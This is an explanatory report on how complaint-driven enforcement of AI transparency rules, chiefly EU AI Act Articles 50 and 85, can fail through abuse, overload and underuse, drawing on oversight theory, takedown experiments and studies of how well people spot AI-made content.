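# Complaint-driven enforcement of AI transparency rules: abuse, overload and underuse

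## What AI transparency rules require and how complaints enter

An AI transparency rule is a legal duty to disclose that AI is in use, to label content that AI made, or to publish information about an AI system or its developer. The European Union's AI Act contains several such duties, and Texas, California and New York City have passed their own. No regulator has the staff to watch every video, chat window and job-application portal, so many of these laws depend on complaint-driven enforcement, in which an agency acts mainly when someone outside it reports a suspected violation. An agency may also be able to open an own-initiative investigation, which needs no complaint, but it must then identify possible violations itself.

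Enforcement that relies on complaints can fail through abuse, overload or underuse. Abuse means that people file false or tactical complaints to harm a target or gain an advantage. Overload means that complaints arrive faster than the agency can handle them, so cases wait or the agency closes them unexamined. Underuse means that violations occur but few or no complaints arrive. An agency can have more than one of these problems at once. For example, it might receive more reports about a famous chatbot than it can handle and none about the software that screens job applicants.

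### Four kinds of rule

The most familiar kind of transparency rule requires a label on AI-made content. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, a political campaign that posts a synthetic video of an opponent must disclose that AI generated or altered it. Article 50(1) separately requires a company that develops a customer-service bot to design it so that customers learn they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.

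Other rules cover decisions that software makes or shapes. New York City, for instance, requires employers to notify candidates when they use certain hiring algorithms. The AI Act's nearest equivalent is Article 26, which will require professional users of certain high-risk AI systems to inform people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. The Act uses "high-risk" for systems in sensitive fields such as recruitment. The July 2026 amendments to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed this duty to December 2027. Separately, Article 86, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces in its current wording, lets a person whom a decision significantly affects demand an explanation afterwards of the part that a high-risk system played in it. It is unclear how much force this right has today, because the amendments also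 postponed the rules that settle which of these systems count as high-risk.

The remaining kind requires developers to publish documents about their models or safety practices. Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act apply to general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products. They require every provider of such a model to publish a summary of the model's training data, among other duties set out in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

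Violations of some of these rules are much easier for outsiders to see than violations of others. Anyone who looks for a training-data summary will notice if it is missing, but few could tell if it is inaccurate. A convincing deepfake without a label looks like a genuine video, and a rejected applicant sees the rejection letter but not the program that ranked the candidates. In such cases, the violation itself keeps people from learning what they would need to know to complain.

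### Article 50 after the July 2026 amendments

Article 50 divides its duties between the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses one professionally. A provider's location makes no difference if the system is on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces, the duties are these:

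| Who owes it | Duty | Main exception | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system that interacts with people | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI | A reasonably observant person would find it obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text | Mark the output in a machine-readable format | Standard editing, or no substantial change to the input | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August |
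| Deployer of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Inform the people exposed to it | Legally permitted use against crime | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer of a system that makes deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | A lighter form of disclosure for evident art, satire or fiction | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployer that publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that the text is artificial | Human review or editorial control, with someone editorially responsible | 2 August 2026 |

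The amendments did not change the substance of these duties, as the law firm Goodwin points out in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). They gave the industry more time, mainly to meet the high-risk rules, and gave older generators four extra months to start marking their output. National authorities and the Commission gained their enforcement powers also on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

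A breach of Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, and for the "small mid-caps" just above them, the maximum is the lower of the two. A group with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks up to €60,000. When setting a fine, an authority must also consider how it learned of the infringement, in particular whether the company reported it.

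For anyone thinking of complaining, the exceptions matter as much as the duties. A reader may correctly suspect that AI wrote an article about a local election but cannot tell whether an editor reviewed it. If one did, and the publisher takes editorial responsibility, nobody has broken Article 50. A private individual who makes an unlabelled deepfake for fun hasn't broken it either, because only professional users count as deployers. Sincere complainants will often be mistaken about such things, so precision, the share of complaints that point to a real violation, could be low even without bad faith.

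The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines covering the borderline cases on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began. *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) noted that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. By November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted.

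### The case for relying on complaints

In *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the Commission tells the public that complaints from individuals will be "an essential contribution to an effective enforcement" of the Act.

A good argument for relying on complaints is that the complainant does the searching, which saves the agency work. On its online form, the Commission asks for the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the alleged infringement, which an inspector would otherwise have to gather. To find unlabelled deepfakes by itself, an agency would have to sample an enormous quantity of content, most of it lawful.

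Complaints can also alert agencies to violations that inspectors don't see. A social media feed differs from one user to the next, and a conversation with a chatbot is normally private. If a companion app sends a customer a message claiming to be human, the customer may be the only person who sees it. Although one such report proves little, forty about the same app would give an agency a fair idea of where to start investigating.

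But the work of detecting violations has moved to members of the public, who are not paid for it and may not know that there was anything to detect. Because complaints are easy to file, they also attract people with other motives. In *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the trade publication PPC Land describes a complaint as the easiest way to start a process that may lead to inspections and fines.

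### What Article 85 gives a complainant

Article 85 of the AI Act sets out the right to complain in two sentences. The first allows any person or organisation with grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act to complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems. The law firm Steptoe, in *What are the rights provided by the AI Act?*, says the complainant does not appear to need any specific interest or legal standing. Latvia's central bank, in Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, lists companies and public interest organisations among the possible users, alongside consumers and affected individuals, so a company can report a competitor.

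The second sentence covers what happens next, but in much less detail. Authorities must ensure that complaints are "taken into account" in their market surveillance, and must handle them under procedures they set themselves. The article sets no deadline, does not require a reply, and gives the complainant no decision to appeal against.

Article 85 refers to the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which was written for products such as toys and machinery. Its chapter *Organisation, activities and obligations of market surveillance authorities* requires authorities to choose their checks according to risk, weighing five factors. The fifth covers consumer complaints, media reports and information from other authorities. The chapter also requires procedures for following up complaints. An authority would therefore break the law if it threw complaints away unread, but probably not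 if it read a complaint and decided that other matters were more urgent.

Authorities describe the right to the public in equally modest terms. Slovenia's communications regulator, in AKOS's *Obligations regarding other AI systems*, says only that it takes complaints into account in its market surveillance. The digital-rights group Hermes Center (2026) wants fixed procedures and time limits for people who assert their rights under the Act. A defender of the present text could answer that Article 85 was never meant to be the main remedy for an injured person. The European Commission's *Recital 170*, part of the Act's preamble, says that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whose rights AI systems harm, and that the right to complain is additional. That answer is stronger for a victim of discrimination, who can go to court, than for a viewer who was misled by an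 unlabelled video but suffered no loss that a court would recognise.

A complainant also has to find the right office. The July amendments gave the AI Office, a part of the Commission, exclusive charge of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Most other systems stay with national authorities. For example, an advertiser might use Instagram's own image generator to make a deepfake and post it there without a label. The AI Office would handle any failure by the generator to add machine-readable marks, but the advertiser is responsible for the missing visible label and answers to a national authority. That authority may take some effort to find. An undated version of the Commission's list named contact points for eight of the 27 member states, three of them provisional, though the number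 has probably risen since.

People complain to the AI Office through a web form, which the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* explains. They must give their names and contact details, and they receive a reference number. The office promises only to tell them if the matter falls outside its remit. Under the new Article 75a, the office may respond to a complaint by demanding information from the company, even before it opens an investigation. It may open one if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Any finding of non-compliance becomes public, but there is no public record of a complaint that never leads to proceedings.

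When a national authority sends the AI Office a reasoned request to look into a company, the office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it will not. The legislators evidently thought this guarantee workable for requests from other agencies, but they did not extend it to the public, presumably because the public is so much more numerous.

### Four legal effects of a complaint

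A complaint can have one of four legal effects, and Article 85 provides for one of them. Which failure poses the greatest risk to a complaint system depends heavily on which effect its complaints have.

In a notice-and-takedown system, such as the American one for online copyright, a private notice leads a platform to remove content before any authority has judged the claim. This makes the system especially easy to abuse, because a false notice works as well as a true one until somebody contests it. Article 50 contains no such mechanism, so a complaint to an authority about an unlabelled video does not by itself get the video removed.

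A complaint can instead oblige an agency to examine the case and tell the complainant the outcome, as it does under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. This duty to handle complaints leads most directly to overload, because the agency's workload grows with the number of complaints and it cannot lawfully ignore the weak ones.

Article 85 treats a complaint as information that the authority must consider but need not act on. This gives some protection against abuse and overload. A rival's false report achieves nothing unless an official finds it persuasive, and an authority facing ten thousand reports can group them, look for patterns and pursue a handful. The protection against overload is only partial, because somebody still has to read the reports. Underuse is the greater danger, because a person who spends an evening collecting screenshots and receives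 only a reference number has little reason to complain again.

In the last type of system, a complaint gives the agency an investigative power it would otherwise lack. In Texas, for example, the attorney general can demand information under the state's AI law only if someone has complained. Underuse does the most damage in this type of system, because the agency cannot use the power at all without a complaint. Under Article 85, a lack of complaints leaves an authority less well informed, but the AI Office can still use its powers on its own initiative. Abuse is a lesser but real worry, since a single tactical complaint may be enough to expose a competitor to official demands.

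The Commission has opened a separate complaint channel for the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, set out in Articles 53 to 55. It says that it "will examine the information received", a firmer commitment than anything in Article 85. But only downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, may use this channel, and the AI Office's general form excludes Articles 53 to 55. A member of the public who notices that a training-data summary is missing therefore has no complaint form to fill in. Downstream providers must identify themselves when they complain about a supplier they depend on. PPC Land reports that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the supplier can obtain access to it to defend itself.

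## What theory predicts about complaints

The theory of complaint-driven enforcement began with the question of how the US Congress can control agencies that it has no time to watch. Much of the reasoning also applies to an agency that enforces AI transparency rules, because it has a similar problem with the companies it regulates.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for trouble themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they let citizens and interest groups watch for it, for instance by giving them access to information and the right to challenge an agency in court. Under the AI Act, an own-initiative investigation is a police patrol and an Article 85 complaint is a fire alarm.

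McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer fire alarms to patrols. In *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a lecture course at MIT, Magazinnik traces this preference to McCubbins and Schwartz's assumption that members of Congress want to be re-elected, and so seek credit and avoid blame. A patrol may spend legislators' time on matters that bother no voter. An alarm comes from someone who already cares, the legislator who responds can take the credit, and interest groups do most of the watching. Because this oversight takes almost no effort from legislators, McCubbins and Schwartz expected Congress not to neglect it.

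This explains why legislators like fire alarms, but it doesn't show that alarms reveal the most serious violations, because legislators aren't blamed for violations that nobody notices. Magazinnik also presents a later criticism from the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter, who argues that agencies adapt to the procedures meant to control them and write rules in their own favour. Companies could presumably adapt to complaint procedures too, for example by making a reporting form hard to find.

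The effect of a complaint also depends on who makes it. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call people who raise the alarm "sentinels" and review what happens when their interests differ from those of the authority they alert. In one model of appeal courts, a judge with extreme views dissents too often, hoping the Supreme Court will correct even marginal decisions. The Supreme Court then learns to ignore the dissents, including those it would have wanted to hear. An advocacy group that reported every doubtful video to a regulator would run the same risk of being ignored.

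### Errors that nobody reports

Someone who could report a mistake may also have good reason to keep quiet. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models an official who decides whether to grant someone a benefit, such as a green card or a medical procedure. The official's judgement is right with probability *q*, where *q* is at least one half. The applicant knows whether he qualifies but wants the benefit either way. A superior, who doesn't know, can pay for an investigation and will penalise the official if it reveals a mistake.

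Applicants complain when they are wrongly refused a benefit, but not when they wrongly receive one. Complaints therefore reveal an official's error only when the error hurts the person able to complain. To find the other errors, the official's superior has to sample approvals, most of which are correct. Prendergast compares this to a police chief checking everyone who was not arrested to find the suspects who should have been.

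The official knows all this, and can avoid complaints by saying yes. Suppose her evidence favours a refusal. If she refuses, she is wrong with probability 1 − *q*, and a complaint then leads to an investigation with probability *r*c. If she approves anyway, she is wrong with probability *q*, but her superior will find out only by checking an approval that nobody has complained about, which happens with probability *r*n. She will refuse honestly only if

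(1 − *q*) × *r*c ≤ *q* × *r*n

If an official is right 80% of the time and a superior investigates every complaint, the superior must check at least 25% of uncontested approvals. Otherwise the official does better by approving cases just to avoid complaints. In the simplest version of Prendergast's model, a superior who ignored the official's incentives would check only 20%. The superior's best policy is to check more approvals than seems worthwhile and to leave some valid complaints uninvestigated. When the official's judgement is only slightly better than a coin toss, the share of valid complaints left uninvestigated can reach about 30%.

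Los Angeles provides some evidence that officials react this way. *Drive and Wave*, a study of the city's police, found that the ratio of arrests to crimes fell by 40% after formal oversight increased in 1998, then returned to its original level when oversight weakened in late 2002. Arrests fell by almost 50% for narcotics and prostitution, crimes which rarely have a victim who would complain if the police did nothing. The county sheriff's department showed no such change, even at stations surrounded by areas the city police patrolled, so a general trend in crime is an unlikely explanation.

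An AI regulator could face similar pressure. A company that is wrongly fined will object through its lawyers, but if the regulator wrongly closes a file on an unlabelled deepfake, the viewers who were deceived will probably never know. A regulator that relied on protests to find its mistakes would therefore tend to become too lenient.

The same reasoning applies to unlabelled deepfakes. A viewer who believes one has been harmed but has no reason to complain until he learns it is fake, while a viewer who recognises it could complain but has lost little. The best-informed victim is usually the person depicted, who knows she never said those words. A theory that people complain when they know they have been harmed would therefore predict more complaints about fakes of real people than about invented witnesses or synthetic street scenes, even if both mislead the same number of viewers.

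A deceived viewer stays silent because he doesn't know he was deceived, unlike the applicant in Prendergast's model, who gains by staying silent. The agency receives no complaint in either case, but a reward for reporting could persuade only someone who knows there is something to report. Prendergast acknowledges that other injured parties may complain, and says the model fits best where those who lose are unaware of the mistake or too poorly organised to protest.

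The model also leaves out abuse. Prendergast assumes that an investigation always reveals the truth, so a false complaint can never succeed. He also assumes that complaining imposes a small burden, because nobody would complain if the burden were too great, and everyone who is refused would complain if it were negligible compared with the possible gain. In that second case, the superior would learn nothing from the complaints.

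### The decision to complain

A simple inequality describes the choice facing someone who has noticed a violation:

*p* × *B* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that a complaint succeeds, *B* is what success is worth to the complainant, and *c* is the cost in time, money and trouble. Suppose a viewer values a label on a misleading video at €20, sees a 5% chance of getting one, and needs an hour, worth €15 to him, to file the complaint. His expected benefit is €1, which is less than the €15 cost, so he does nothing. A politician depicted in the video might value the label at €10,000. Her case is no stronger than his, so her chance is also 5%, but her expected benefit is €500 and she complains.

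The viewer gains little from complaining, partly because everyone else who sees the video would also benefit from the label. Each viewer can therefore leave the complaining to someone else. Cameron and Gordon describe the same problem among voters, who can all benefit from the few who follow what politicians do.

Some evidence on the burden of complaining comes from Chicago, where the city suddenly moved the centre that takes complaints about the police. *Going the Extra Mile* used the move to estimate the effect of a greater burden, and found that it deterred people from reporting misconduct, especially those who had sought help from the police. According to the study's model, the extra burden would lower the rate of sustained allegations about failure to provide service, but raise it for constitutional violations. A greater burden can therefore change which kinds of violation come to light,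 as well as how many.

People who file false complaints have one more thing to consider:

*p* × *B* > *c* + expected penalty

In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) break the expected penalty for lying into three factors: the chance that a liar is caught, the chance that a caught liar is punished, and the size of the punishment. Suppose a company would gain €100,000 if a regulator acted against its rival. If a false complaint has a 2% chance of success, its expected gain is €2,000. Preparing the complaint costs €500. A €20,000 fine, with a 10% chance of exposure and a 50% chance of punishment after exposure, adds an expected €1,000, so the complaint is still profitable. If the agency doubled the chance of exposure to 20%, the total expected cost would rise from €1,500 to €2,500, and the company would expect to lose money by complaining.

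A penalty for lying doesn't guarantee that the complaints people still file are true. As Lupia and McCubbins point out, the recipient can infer only that the message is true or that the sender thought the lie worth the penalty. A modest fine should therefore deter people acting out of petty spite more reliably than it deters a rival with a large market at stake. It could also discourage sincere people, who may fear that an agency will mistake an honest error for a lie. That would be a concern under Article 50, because its exceptions often depend on facts that outsiders can't see.

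Lupia and McCubbins identify three other conditions that help a recipient learn from an informant: the informant shares the recipient's aims, someone may verify the message, or an informed person has visibly spent effort or money. If all four conditions are absent, the recipient learns nothing from the message. Verification is probably the easiest of the four for an AI regulator to provide, at least where it can demand records from the company.

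People are less calculating than the inequality implies. Some complain out of anger or civic duty, and others stay away because official procedures intimidate them. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) note that, for requests to government in general, such models often predict how populations behave even though they rarely predict how individuals do. The inequality also applies only to people who have noticed the violation.

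### Automatic removal and drafting by AI

Two changes could alter this calculation considerably. One is automatic removal under a notice-and-takedown system. The other is software that writes complaints cheaply.

| Term | Automatic removal | Drafting by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | Rises sharply for true and false notices alike | Rises only if better writing persuades the official |
| Benefit | Rises for anyone who wants the content gone quickly | May rise if the software finds further grounds or claims |
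| Cost | Little direct change | Falls |
| Expected penalty | Falls if nobody examines uncontested notices | Little change for each complaint |

Suppose automatic removal raised the chance of success to 90%. The viewer's expected gain would then be €18, more than the €15 his hour is worth, which would reduce underuse. But the rival's expected gain would rise from €2,000 to €90,000. At the original chances of exposure and punishment, it would take a fine of about €1.8 million to deter the false notice. Even a temporary removal can be useful. A campaign that got an opponent's genuine video taken down for the three days before an election would achieve its aim even if the platform later restored the video.

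Drafting software reduces the time and effort of complaining. Schmitz and colleagues write that AI agents can spare people from learning the rules, filling in forms and the strain of repeated dealings with officials. Earlier technology has had similar effects, and they cite a study in which an app for requesting city services in Boston increased reports by 33%. If software cut the viewer's hour to a couple of minutes, worth 50 cents, his expected gain of €1 would justify a complaint. The rival was already willing to spend €500, so the saving would hardly affect whether it filed a single complaint, but it could now afford to file a hundred.

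Schmitz and colleagues found 84 surges in demand on public services, across 11 jurisdictions, that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. Ten involved regulatory complaints. In 87% of the cases, the mechanism was easier text generation, usually with a person still handling the rest of the process. Most users appeared to act in good faith. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the surges, and some of the increases began before the release of ChatGPT. Their selection also favours services where someone noticed AI-written text and reported it publicly.

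American court records give clearer evidence about quality. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share from plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% before the release of ChatGPT to 16.94% afterwards. Among the documents that opened lawsuits filed without lawyers, the study flagged those whose style suggested AI drafting. The flagged documents contained more legal citations, but courts dismissed 61.1% of those cases, compared with 53.6% of the others. A larger share of the flagged documents came from first-time filers, which makes it less likely that a few habitual litigants explain the pattern.

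These are associations, and the style test cannot prove that a particular plaintiff used AI. But the pattern is consistent with the inequality, which predicts that when the cost of filing falls, cases with a smaller chance of success become worth filing. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports a similar gap between writing quality and results in petitions. After the platform introduced an AI writing tool, human raters' average score for writing quality rose from 2.73 to 3.43, but petitions did not achieve better outcomes.

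The effort needed to write a complaint used to separate people with a serious grievance from people with a passing irritation. AI drafting removes most of that effort, so Prendergast's warning about complaints that take almost no effort applies to it directly. A regulator therefore shouldn't take fluent writing as a sign of a strong complaint.

### Why most sincere reports can be wrong

Most complaints can be mistaken even when every complainant is honest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts break a labelling rule, and viewers flag 60% of the violations and 40% of the lawful posts. They would flag 30 violations and 380 of the 950 lawful posts. Only 30 of the 410 flags would be correct, a precision of about 7%.

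Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

P(violation | flag) = (0.60 × 0.05) ÷ (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95) ≈ 0.073

The result is low mainly because lawful posts far outnumber unlawful ones. If half of the 1,000 posts broke the rule, 60% of the same viewers' flags would be correct. Greater accuracy would also help. If there were still only 50 violations but viewers wrongly flagged 5% of lawful posts instead of 40%, the share of correct flags would rise to about 39%. These rates are illustrative, and experiments would have to measure how well people can actually spot AI content.

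An inspector who picked posts at random would find a violation in one of every 20, while one who checked the flagged posts would find one in about every 14. Under these assumptions, relying on the public's reports is only slightly more efficient than a police patrol, and 20 violations remain unreported.

Several reports about the same post are more informative than one. If ten viewers judged a post independently and all ten flagged it, the chance of a violation would be about 75%. But viewers often make the same mistake for the same reason, such as an odd-looking face in a genuine photograph, and a coordinated campaign can produce any number of flags. An agency that simply counted reports would therefore be easy to mislead.

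Real fire alarms have a similar problem. Montgomery County in Maryland dispatched crews to 18,614 fire-related calls in 2024. Automatic alarms generated nearly 60% of these, and only 5% of the automatic calls involved a real emergency. Sending a crew anyway makes sense, because people could die if the county ignored a real fire. An agency has less reason to investigate every report of an unlabelled advertisement when so few are valid, unless it can check each one in a few minutes.

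The precision example leaves out differences between reporters and between violations. The person depicted in a fake will be right far more often than a random viewer, and one deceptive election video may matter more than 20 unlabelled product pictures. The example also assumes that everyone who suspects a violation reports it. In practice, people complain only if they think it is worth the trouble, and those who do may be better informed than those who don't, or they may just be angrier.

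### How a backlog grows

If an agency can close 1,000 cases a year but receives 1,450 complaints, its backlog grows by 450 a year. After two years, 900 cases are waiting. If the agency takes cases in order, someone who complains then will wait about eleven months before anyone opens the file.

The backlog remains after the surge ends. If complaints fell to 1,000 a year, the agency would keep up with new ones, but the 900 old cases would still be ahead of them, so every new complainant would still wait eleven months. If extra staff closed another 300 cases a year, clearing the backlog would take three years. If only 7% of complaints were right, about 930 of the 1,000 cases the agency handles each year would concern conduct that broke no rule.

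This arithmetic assumes that every case takes the same amount of work and that the agency must work through each one. That is roughly true where the agency has a duty to handle complaints, although a standard reply still takes less time than a full investigation. Article 85 imposes no such duty, so the same 1,450 complaints need not produce the same queue.

It also assumes that people keep complaining at the same rate however long they wait, but the inequality suggests that sincere people give up as delay reduces the benefit of complaining. A label that arrives eleven months after an election, for example, is of little use to a voter. The queue may then stop growing while the violations continue. Delay does much less to deter a company that only wants to tell customers that its rival faces a pending complaint.

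## Experiments and test submissions

A false notice succeeds only if the platform complies with it without discovering that it is false. Researchers have studied how easily this happens by staging takedown disputes in a laboratory and by sending invented complaints to real companies. Others have tested whether people can recognise AI-made content, which affects every system that relies on the public to report it.

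### A takedown dispute in the laboratory

Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, had 148 students at a Dutch university play a game with the incentives of notice-and-takedown. One player represented a platform that had received a notice and the other represented the creator of the content, but the students knew these roles only as players A and B. The content was a drawing of a maze, and the platform had 15 seconds to decide whether the maze had a solution. Answering "yes" meant removing the content, and "no" meant keeping it. Half the mazes had a solution, so half the imaginary notices were justified.

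Each player began a round with 10 tokens. A removal cost the creator 4 tokens and the platform nothing, even if the removal was wrong. Each time the platform wrongly kept content up, its risk of losing everything it had earned over five rounds rose by ten percentage points. The creator could pay 2 tokens to contest a removal, but the computer forwarded only a quarter of these objections to the platform. Each forwarded objection cost the platform 1 token unless it restored the content.

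Creators could therefore expect to end up with fewer tokens by contesting a removal than by accepting it. A creator who accepted kept 6 tokens, while one who contested could expect at most 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5, even if the platform gave in to every objection it received.

Platforms decided 28% of cases wrongly in the first 15 rounds and 42% in the last 15, when the players knew the game well. In those last rounds, 72% of the errors were wrongful removals, and platforms took down about 57% of the lawful content. With practice, then, platforms became more cautious and less accurate. Creators learned to give up, contesting 20% of removals at first and 12% later.

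For 76 of the students, the second half of the game added an outside body that could overrule the platform. Taking a dispute there cost the creator 5 tokens. If the creator won, the platform had to pay 8 tokens and restore the content. Creators now contested 44% of removals. Of the 97 disputes they could have taken to the outside body, they took 90 and won 58. The final outcome was correct in 75% of cases, compared with 58% in the group that had no such body. Platforms earned about 1.2 tokens less per round and creators almost 1 token more.

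Most of the gain came from creators using the outside body, and little came from platforms making better decisions. The platforms' first decisions were still wrong in 37% of cases, which was not a statistically significant improvement. On difficult mazes, they did no better than before. Many disputes over AI labels, such as whether an editor reviewed an article, would be similarly difficult.

The 75% is also a best case, because the outside body in the game never made a mistake. When Fiala and Husovec compared the same students before and after that body was introduced, correct outcomes rose only from 70% to 75%, which could be chance. They think this gain was smaller because the earlier rounds included the period before platforms had learned to remove too much.

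The game had no human complainants and no regulator. The computer made half the notices valid, so the experiment could not measure how many false notices people would send or how many violations they would leave unreported. The platforms behaved much like the officials in Prendergast's model, who avoid whichever error will get them into trouble. But a platform that ignores a valid notice may be liable for the content, while a regulator that sets aside an Article 85 complaint risks very little.

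### Invented notices to real companies

Two early European tests used texts whose copyright had plainly expired. For *How 'Liberty' Disappeared from Cyberspace* (2004), Ahlert, Marsden and Yung posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) on one American and one British website. They complained to the two hosting companies on behalf of an invented John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation. The British company removed the page within 24 hours, although, according to EDRi's *Study* (2004), the page opened by stating that the text was freely available. The American company first asked for a declaration of good faith, and the researchers did not pursue the complaint further.

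Because the test covered only one company in each country, it could not show that American law caused the difference. Nas (2004), in *The Multatuli Project*, ran a similar test on ten Dutch internet providers for the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. The text targeted by the complaint dated from 1871 and carried a line saying it was in the public domain. The complaint came from a Hotmail address in the name of a fictitious society.

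Seven of the ten providers removed the text, one of them within three hours. Another sent the complainant its customer's address, telephone number and year of birth without being asked. Three providers asked for a completed questionnaire. Nas returned it with no new argument and with the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall, but two of them removed the text anyway. The third noticed that the copyright had expired and rejected the complaint. Of the other two that left the text up, one distrusted the Hotmail address. The other left it up only because it never dealt with the complaint.

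The fictional customers never answered their providers' warnings, so the 70% is the removal rate when nobody defends the content. Real customers might have prevented some removals. The test also covered only ten companies in one country, so its rate can't be applied to today's platforms. Still, Fiala and Husovec cite later field tests, from 2011 and 2017, in which hosts again complied too readily with false notices.

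Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must let anyone report content they consider illegal. Platforms publish the number of actions they take on these notices, and a public EU database collects their reasons for individual decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared the two records and found they often differed by a factor of ten or more. X reported hundreds of thousands of actions on these notices, but the database contained none of them. Even accurate records would not show how many notices were false. A tester who submits an invented notice knows it is false and can follow it from the reporting form to the outcome.

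Researchers can learn little about a public authority from test notices sent to hosts, because an authority has different duties and usually can't delete anything itself. The nearest equivalent for an authority is a test complaint to its own intake desk, such as the calls that auditors placed in New York. Such a test would still show only how the authority treats the complaints it gets.

### Can people recognise AI-made content?

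The hit rate is the share of AI-made items that people correctly call AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that they wrongly call AI. People won't complain about unlabelled fakes that they miss, and they may accuse someone innocent if they mistake a genuine item for AI.

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent video clips each of everyday scenes, half of them AI-made. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) tested 87 viewers on film, history and nature clips. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers judged nearly 18,000 videos, most of them AI-generated.

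In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested 136 people without forensic training on the kind of photographs submitted in consumer and insurance disputes. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 1,667 adults' judgments of portraits.

The last column below applies each pair of rates to a feed in which 5% of the items are AI-made.

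| Material | Study | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday video | Xue and colleagues | 62% | 37% | 8% |
| Film, history and nature video | Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 36% | 8% |
| Crisis video | *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | 60% | 23% | 12% |
| Photographs as evidence | Tan and colleagues | 65% | 36% | 9% |
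| Portraits | Kim and colleagues | 85% | 14% | 24% |

In a feed of 1,000 everyday clips, 50 of them AI-made, viewers like those in the study by Xue and colleagues would flag about 31 of the AI clips and 347 genuine ones, and miss the other 19 AI clips. Not all of the 31 would be violations, because Article 50 doesn't require a visible label on all AI-made content.

The portrait results are much better, probably because the task was easier. Each picture showed a single face, the participants had practised on four examples with feedback, and the fakes came from generators available in July 2025. Accuracy also fell with age, from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among those in their sixties. Pavão (2025) deliberately chose difficult images for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, and 165 users classified only 54% of them correctly.

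How often people recognize synthetic content depends heavily on which generator made it. In Tan and colleagues' study, participants caught 93% of the images from the easiest generator but only 48.5% from the hardest. If complaints followed the same pattern, an agency would mostly receive complaints about people who used weak or outdated software. False alarms varied with what the content showed. Tan and colleagues' participants called 51% of real receipts synthetic, and viewers in *Synthetic Realities* misjudged about half of the real nature footage.

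Practice helps somewhat. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), seeing examples raised participants' hit rate for images from 42% to 56% and lowered their false alarm rate from about 22% to 18%.

People probably notice less in daily life than they did in these experiments. The participants knew that some items might be artificial and had to judge each one, but nothing prompts somebody scrolling through a feed to do that.

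The experiments may also understate the accuracy of actual complaints, since people can choose not to report suspicions they doubt. The evidence on this is mixed. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from about 30% for judgments made with very little confidence to 82% for those made with complete confidence. But Xue and colleagues found that confidence was a poor guide to skill. The weakest quarter of their participants got 45% of the clips right and felt 62% certain on average, while the strongest quarter got 82% right and felt 67% certain. An agency would learn something by asking complainants how sure they were, but many confident complainants would still be wrong.

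### Voices and text

Studies of AI-generated voices usually report overall accuracy, which combines misses and false alarms. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites one large experiment in which listeners were right about 73% of the time and another in which they were right about 60% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people who listened to simulated scam calls were right 37.5% of the time, but a group that small gives only a very rough estimate.

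*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants heard a clone of the voice of a professor they knew. They recognised it as fake only 37% of the time. People who know the person imitated may therefore be no better placed to complain than strangers.

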